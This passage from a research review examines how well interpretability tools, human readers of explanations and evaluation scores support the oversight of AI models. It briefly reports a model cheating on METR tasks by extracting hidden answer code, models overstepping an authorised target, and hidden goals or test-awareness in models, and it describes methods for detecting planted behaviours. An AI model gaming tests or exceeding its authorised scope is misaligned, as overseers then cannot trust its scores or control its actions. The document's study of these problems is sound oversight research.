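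The logit lens had therefore mostly detected that the input mentioned a colour, for example, which the investigator could already see. It gave almost no information about whether colour affected the decision. SAE scores were no better than chance at separating the fields used in a rule from the other fields. An overseer who finds a "postcode" feature active in a lending model can likewise wrongly conclude that the model bases its decisions on postcode, when the feature may be active only because the application contains one.

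Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The agent tested 78 versions, including some that used SAE features and attention weights. The resulting investigator scored only 1 to 2 points higher than relevance patching, and the agent found no new source of useful information.

However, these results may understate how useful the logit lens is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training had damaged the Pando models. They studied 80 of the models that had learned only to answer yes or no. These had lost some of their ability to chat, and the style of their written reasoning had changed markedly. Retraining them with DPO, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, largely repaired the damage. The logit lens also tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general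 ability. This is a correlation, and Wang and colleagues highlight it for only one of the nine tools they tested, but it suggests that a null result on a damaged model may not hold for a healthy one.

### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

Real overseers mostly face behaviours that no experimenter put there. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues describe CHIVE, an automated system that collects such behaviours and works out their causes by experiment:

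1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI investigator edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. An independent judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function, `randomNum`, with two parameters named `max` and `min`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, without changing what the program does, the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts. It returned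 with names such as `upper` and `lower`. Anyone who knows that such names trigger the error can predict it in other programs and prevent it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each item describes an edit and claims that it would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was no more than 15, and dropped the cases in between. The false claims were plausible because they came from ideas the investigator had thought worth testing. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without tools or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

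None of the three tools helped. On the 1,294 claims about Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues varied how often the predictor could use each tool and how much tool output it received. The change in AUROC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also tried overnight to find better prompts and settings, but failed. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

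The tools' output changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better, as when it revealed an association that the model had memorised. But misleading or missing information cancelled out these gains. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would alter and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions made the causal link explicit for only 0.6%. In the `randomNum` case, an overseer might read that the model is representing parameter names and a numerical range, and still have to guess that one caused the error in the other.

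The logit lens had a similar problem in Pando, where it detected the content of the task but not how the model used it. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradient methods, which did best in Pando, so we don't know whether those would help with natural behaviours.

### What the CHIVE test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the result of the edit, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. A complete CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. They defend the test as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Researchers have less reason to trust a tool on those questions if it fails on ones they can check. The inference isn't certain, because a tool might be better at detecting a suspicion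 than at explaining a programming error.

The predictor also could not be allowed to change prompts or activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. This rule excludes steering and activation patching, which some investigators would rely on. Nobody knows the highest achievable score. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them, so even an excellent tool might raise the score only slightly.

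Another objection is that interpretability tools are meant to suggest causes, whereas this test checks a cause that has already been supplied. Karvonen and colleagues respond with four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural language autoencoders to explain strange behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an overseer could ask a language model for ten possible causes before using any interpretability tool, and then test them with edits.

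### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. They showed each model one of its own conversations, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. Qwen3.5-397B also conducted the investigations of itself, so it couldn't have improved by copying a stronger investigator.

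Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including some whose prompts came from a different source. They also improved on planted hints, a kind of problem absent from their training. This improvement was broader than the one Hase and Potts achieved by training models on hints. But the two models only reached about the same level as Opus 4.8, which had no such training and had only read the conversation.

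There was also no sign that the training taught the models to introspect. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues did find that models' own explanations had a small advantage over explanations from other models, but they tested much larger models with a different method.

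Results were worse when the models had to explain their behaviour in their own words. Training helped the larger model, but not the smaller one, identify hints as the cause of its answers. In new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

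### Traces of narrow training

Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders helped in some auditing games but failed on CHIVE. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers usually plant behaviours by fine-tuning a finished model (training it further) on a small dataset about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this makes the behaviour unusually easy to detect.

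Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words, which for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they amplified the difference and added it back to the model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with investment tips.

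An AI investigator with this information identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, asking each model at most five questions. Without it, the best investigator did so for 39%, using 50 questions. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can do better on them by always favouring that subject. When they removed the trace, the models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

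Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace, so overseers of commercial models can't expect the method to work as well as it did in these experiments. They would also need a copy of the model from before the change, which an outside auditor may not have.

Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the trace, and they recommend doing this when building model organisms. Szablewski and colleagues show that this doesn't reliably fix the problem. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to discover the quirks with activation oracles and other white-box methods.

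The same quirk could be easy or hard to find, depending on how the model acquired it. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods often differed between quirks, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma models. Random variation probably doesn't explain these differences, since retraining the models for one quirk with the data in a different order gave similar results.

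Quirks were hardest to find when a model had picked them up indirectly. Szablewski and colleagues had models with quirks write ordinary replies, then trained other models on those replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these "students" 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The students nevertheless showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did. One possible reason for the gap is that the data used for direct training have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, and the students never saw those data. These models all have only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

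### Which kind of test resembles the real problem

Planted and natural behaviours differ in more than training. A successful strategy in auditing games is to look for concepts in the activations that don't belong there. If a model has learned to keep the word "leaf" secret, an investigator may find "leaf" in its activations during a conversation that never mentions leaves. The causes that CHIVE identifies, such as the parameter names in the program, are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations is expected and doesn't show that they caused anything.

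Wang and colleagues' experiments on medical models suggest that success also depends on the particular behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased choices in medical exam questions, such as preferring low doses for Asian patients or aggressive treatment for young ones, and had an AI auditor look for the bias in 163 versions. The auditor did best on race and worst on age. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering made the results for age worse. Without white-box tools, the auditor's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought. The auditor therefore tended to find the biases that the models wrote down, which is the elicitation confounder in a more realistic setting.

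The dangers that worry overseers most have features of both categories. A hidden goal that a model acquired during ordinary training would come from broad and varied data, like the behaviours in CHIVE, so it might leave no obvious trace. But the goal might also be absent from the prompt, as in an auditing game, and then an out-of-place concept could reveal it. Tools that fail to explain a programming error might therefore still detect such a goal. This can't be checked yet because no test set of naturally acquired hidden goals exists.

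### AI investigators and human overseers

Apart from the teams in 2025, the investigators in these experiments were language models. Using models makes large comparisons possible, but it also makes the results harder to apply to people. AuditBench required 16 runs for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 investigations, which is more than any group of human experts could do.

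Haiku's failures in AuditBench are the least likely to apply to human experts. An expert who has paid for a tool will probably use it, and may recognise a clue about programming tests that Haiku missed, so the white-box tools might help experts more. CHIVE's null result is harder to explain by the investigator's weakness, because several of the strongest models available read the output and none could use it. With five uses of the SAE tool, the predictor could receive up to 2,400 feature labels for a single claim. A human overseer would read a small fraction of these and would have to choose which.

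Human and AI investigators could also react differently to the same misleading evidence. The false confessions from honesty steering lowered Haiku's success rate, but the experiments did not test whether they would convince a person, or for how long.

The experiments also don't measure whether investigators know when they are wrong. CHIVE's predictors gave probabilities, but Karvonen and colleagues scored them by accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy counts a wrong answer at 99% confidence the same as one at 51%. AUROC depends only on how the claims are ranked, so it doesn't show whether nine in ten of those rated at 90% are true. The researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities they already have with the measured outcomes. A tool that left accuracy unchanged but made investigators more confident would be worse than no tool, and these scores wouldn't reveal it.

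## Experiments on people who read explanations and dashboards

Experimenters can ask readers how sure they are and compare that with how often they are right. In several recent experiments with language models, explanations or better displays made people more confident but no more accurate. In others, explanations clearly improved people's decisions, perhaps because readers could check what they were reading.

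Most of these experiments show people an AI's answer with an explanation and ask whether the answer is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. An explanation that makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, so their overall accuracy may hardly change.

People can spot a model's wrong answer without understanding the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), an early study of this kind, separately measured whether people can predict a model's outputs, how closely they follow those outputs, and whether they notice its errors. The recent experiments mostly measure the last two, so they are better evidence about whether people catch errors than about whether they understand the model.

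### Separating the answer from the explanation

If people do better with an explained AI answer than with no help, the answer alone may be responsible. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation by showing them in stages. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one missing. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that mattered. Participants could change their answer after each stage.

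| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation didn't make them more accurate, but it did produce a small, statistically significant rise in confidence. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time, since nobody saw it a third time without an explanation.

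In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups and chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People scored 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding explanations or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference to scores. People given written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option, but the differences in error correction across the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

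A third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, well above the AI. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). A logic question contains all the relevant facts, so a reader can check an argument line by line, which is harder with a verbal description of a visual pattern. That would explain the difference, but the experiments didn't test it. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably by mistake, so the result needs replication.

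*LLM4Trust* (2026) also reports a benefit. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness, and were 29% more accurate and 25% more confident when they had a language model's explanations.

Explanations have a small benefit when averaged over many studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of earlier experiments. People did better with explained AI advice than with no support, but little better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found differences as small as 0.07 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.07 means the average person with an explanation does better than about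 53% of people without one. The benefit could still be large on some tasks, such as the logic questions, and absent on others.

### What people take from a chain of thought

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people can use a model's reasoning to judge answers they couldn't easily work out themselves. The researchers recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates online and gave them difficult physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

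| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large as it was with two-sided explanations. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

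Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by just 4 points. The two-sided explanation lowered it by 7 points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. The results are compatible with two-sided explanations having either a useful effect or no effect.

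Other experiments better support the worry about one-sided explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same with explanations from language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance largely on the questions the AI got wrong, though this analysis was exploratory. People's overall accuracy didn't change.

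Readers' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. In the exam study, people rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model had written the arguments afterwards. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (56% of the time, against 67%). Some of these ratings may have been high because people had already decided that the answer was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested flawed chains of thought about moral questions, found that people tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with its verdict, and that a confident tone made them less likely to notice its errors.

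Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, came closer to testing whether readers understand the model. They took chains of thought from two reasoning models on school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. They showed 80 graduates the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had changed the later sentence when deleted. Exactly one had. Participants were right 29% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. Neither their academic background nor how well they expected to do predicted their scores. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 10 of those 25.

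The average combines two different results. Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, well above chance, and 21% on Qwen3's, below chance. The test may also mark sensible readings as wrong. In one example, the problem mentions sprints of 60 metres, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the sprint length, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the restatement probably changes nothing because the model can still read the length in the problem, which is another case of overdetermination. A reader who picks the restatement may know where the number could have come from but still can't predict what the deletion will do.

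### Supervising an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for instance by browsing websites or editing code, and leaves a record for its user to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use these records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, browses the web and records its actions, explanations and screenshots.

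In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of condensing the record. People correctly judged 39% of wrong outputs with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested each display on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong outputs often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly.

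For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the outputs were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that both additional correct judgements were of correct outputs, and that participants accepted wrong outputs 11 times out of 24 with each display.

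The new display changed participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On a 7-point scale, people using the old display had an average confidence of 5.05 when they accepted a right output and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. Rechecking only the cases that felt uncertain would therefore have helped an overseer catch errors with the old display but not with the new one. The sample is tiny, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence on wrongly accepted outputs barely excludes zero.

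*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined in more detail how people checked code. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that these automatic checks covered only basic functions.

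Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). Of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it. Lack of effort doesn't explain most of the failures:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
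| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check.)

The largest loss is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a person has to work out what the program should do in a case they haven't been shown.

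### Why readers miss errors

One proposed cause is overload. Users of Magentic-UI complained that its record was so long and repetitive that it was hard to return to. With a redesigned display, users found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, though this difference could be chance. But they missed as many wrong outputs as before, so making the record easier to navigate wasn't enough.

People may also take the presence of an explanation as a reason to believe the answer. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study defended wrong judgements by pointing out that the display contained supporting evidence. In the staged puzzle experiment, confidence rose only after the explanation appeared, which fits this idea. But that experiment can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. Doing so would require giving some people a fluent explanation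 with no relevant content, which neither the puzzle study nor the exam study did.

A third possibility is that people anchor on the AI's verdict, so that once they see "accurate" or a row of green ticks, they look for reasons to agree. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this because it varied which parts of the AI's output people saw. Raters recruited online checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant could search the web, select quotations, give its reasoning, label the sentence and state its confidence. The study compared ten versions of this help, each with different raters.

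Showing raters the assistant's reasoning, labels and confidence led them to over-rely on it. Showing them only the search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. These raters still had an AI's help and plenty to read, but they had to reach the verdict themselves. This suggests that the AI's judgements contributed to overreliance, although the experiment removed the labels and reasoning together, so it doesn't show which contributed more.

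### Designs that helped

Dividing the work between the AI and people also improved accuracy in the fact-checking study. The AI rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people rated 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people evidence without verdicts raised it to 91.3%.

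As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions with verdicts made them perform worse. A developer that tests a display in a single session with new staff could therefore find a benefit that disappears within months.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance, according to research that Jain and colleagues review. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that such methods take effort. Even when participants always answered first, as in the staged puzzle experiment, the explanation still raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching when the AI disagreed. That is good if their confidence is justified, but otherwise they keep their own mistakes.

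Showing uncertainty has had mixed results. On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities had the highest rate of error correction, but on the logic questions they scored 47%, slightly below those who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that sources, and visible inconsistencies in an explanation, made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

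An obvious way to counter one-sided explanations is to include arguments against the answer. The exam study suggests a benefit but is too small to establish one. In a review of earlier work, Jain and colleagues find that contrasting explanations reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. An overseer might accept that trade-off when deciding whether to release a dangerous model, where a false alarm leads to some extra testing. It would be harder to accept in routine monitoring, where most outputs are fine.

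Feedback on past mistakes looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but got better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since nobody did the second round without feedback. Participants did not get better at knowing when they had failed, as their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

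Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. Asking people what they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are, at least when one compares each person's answer with their own usual rating.

### Do the results apply to professional overseers?

The people who oversee frontier models differ from online volunteers in skill, time and motivation. Skill probably helps, and knowing the subject seems to matter more than being familiar with AI agents. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only seven people were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The technology workers who checked Magentic-UI were also familiar with agents, but they still accepted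 nearly half of the wrong outputs in the last study.

Professionals can also spend longer on a case, rerun the model and consult colleagues. Participants in the coding study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although fixing a defect itself takes time. Not every professional works this way. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticises controlled studies for mostly using artificial checking tasks.

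The experiments are easier than real oversight in one respect. In most of them, 40% to 50% of the outputs were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a serious fault in a released model might appear once in thousands of conversations. The coding study hints at how long runs of success affect people. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

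The tasks also differ from those an overseer of frontier models faces. Jain and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research used stylised problems, such as predicting people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. These problems involve a handful of inputs and an outcome that somebody can look up. An overseer can't look up whether a model would behave differently if it detected signs of a test. The percentages from these studies therefore shouldn't be applied to oversight of frontier models. The finding that confidence can rise without accuracy is more likely to apply there, because it has appeared with both visual puzzles and web research, and among both technology workers and volunteers.

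There is less evidence about dashboards of internal features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes one called SAEfarer, for models that sort texts into categories. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, it shows passages that activate the feature, the model's right and wrong classifications of them, and how the predicted categories vary with the feature's strength. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people who read such dashboards predict a model's behaviour better than people who don't.

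SAEfarer also lets users type their own text and see whether it activates the feature, which would make part of that experiment easy to run. Half the participants would study the dashboard, and the other half would see only the model's inputs and outputs. Everyone would then predict how the model will classify new texts, including some that don't fit the feature's apparent meaning, and say how likely each prediction is to be right. Comparing the predictions and confidence ratings with the model's answers would measure both accuracy and overconfidence.

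## What evaluation scores show and what they hide

An evaluation score is easier to read than a dashboard of features, but it leaves out just as much. Suppose an assistant is 99% accurate for 95% of its users and 60% accurate for the other 5%, perhaps because they write in a less common language. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 97.05\%$$

so the dashboard shows 97%, the same as for a system that is 97% accurate for everybody. If a million users ask one question each, the assistant makes 29,500 errors, and 20,000 of them affect the 50,000 people in the smaller group.

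An update could raise this score and still make the assistant worse for those people. If accuracy goes from 99% to 99.5% for the majority and from 60% to 55% for the rest, the overall score rises to about 97.3%. An overseer who looked only at the overall score would approve the update.

### Subgroups, error bars and item-level results

Testers can fix this by reporting accuracy separately for each group, provided they have enough questions from each. A random sample of 500 questions would include only about 25 from the smaller group, and if the assistant answered 15 of those correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 80%. Testers therefore have to add extra questions from small groups and give each question from those groups less weight in the total.

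Evaluators also have to know which groups to separate. Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in 2023 that evaluators should publish the result for every test item as well as the totals. Other people can then look for groups that the evaluators missed.

Item-level results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose an older model solves 375 of 500 problems and a newer one solves 405, a gain of 6 percentage points. From the totals alone, the margin of error on that gain is about 5 points. If the item-level results show that the newer model solved 40 problems the older one missed, and missed 10 that the older one solved, the margin falls below 3 points, because both models faced the same mixture of easy and hard problems.

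*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

If evaluators publish everything, a developer may train on the questions, deliberately or not. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the results for each item but keeping the questions private, or by showing the questions only to outside auditors.

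### What a clean record rules out

Averages are particularly uninformative about rare failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tests, it passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

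The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 tests are 50 scenarios, each worded 20 ways, and the system nearly always treats the different wordings alike, there are effectively 50 tests and the limit is closer to 6%.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. Even 20 runs of each model would show that Astra did better on this test. But zero oversteps in 20 runs would be compatible with a much higher true rate than zero in 1,000, so readers need the number of runs to judge how often Astra might overstep.

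### One model, several time horizons

A single number can also depend on choices that its readers never see. METR's time horizon is a good example, because METR has explained the choices in detail. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model several times on each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and fits a curve:

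$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The curve through these two points implies a success rate of roughly 70% on one-hour tasks. Anyone who took "nearly five hours" as the length of job they could safely hand over would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

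Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that estimating a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, or every model would appear to fall short of 99%. The 50% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

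Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and the shape of the curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Almost all the difference came from a few public research-engineering tasks on which this model did unusually well.

In the same analysis, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model had in effect done better. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays higher for long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so the 80% horizon nearly doubled while the 50% horizon fell.

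GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a bigger problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its usual setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

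| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits Sol with a skill the tasks weren't designed to measure. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

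METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. That seems reasonable, but an overseer who saw only "11.3 hours" on a dashboard would not know that METR had based its conclusion on other evidence.

### The harness is part of what the test measures

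To take an interactive test, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions, and determines what it can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently the player solves them compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

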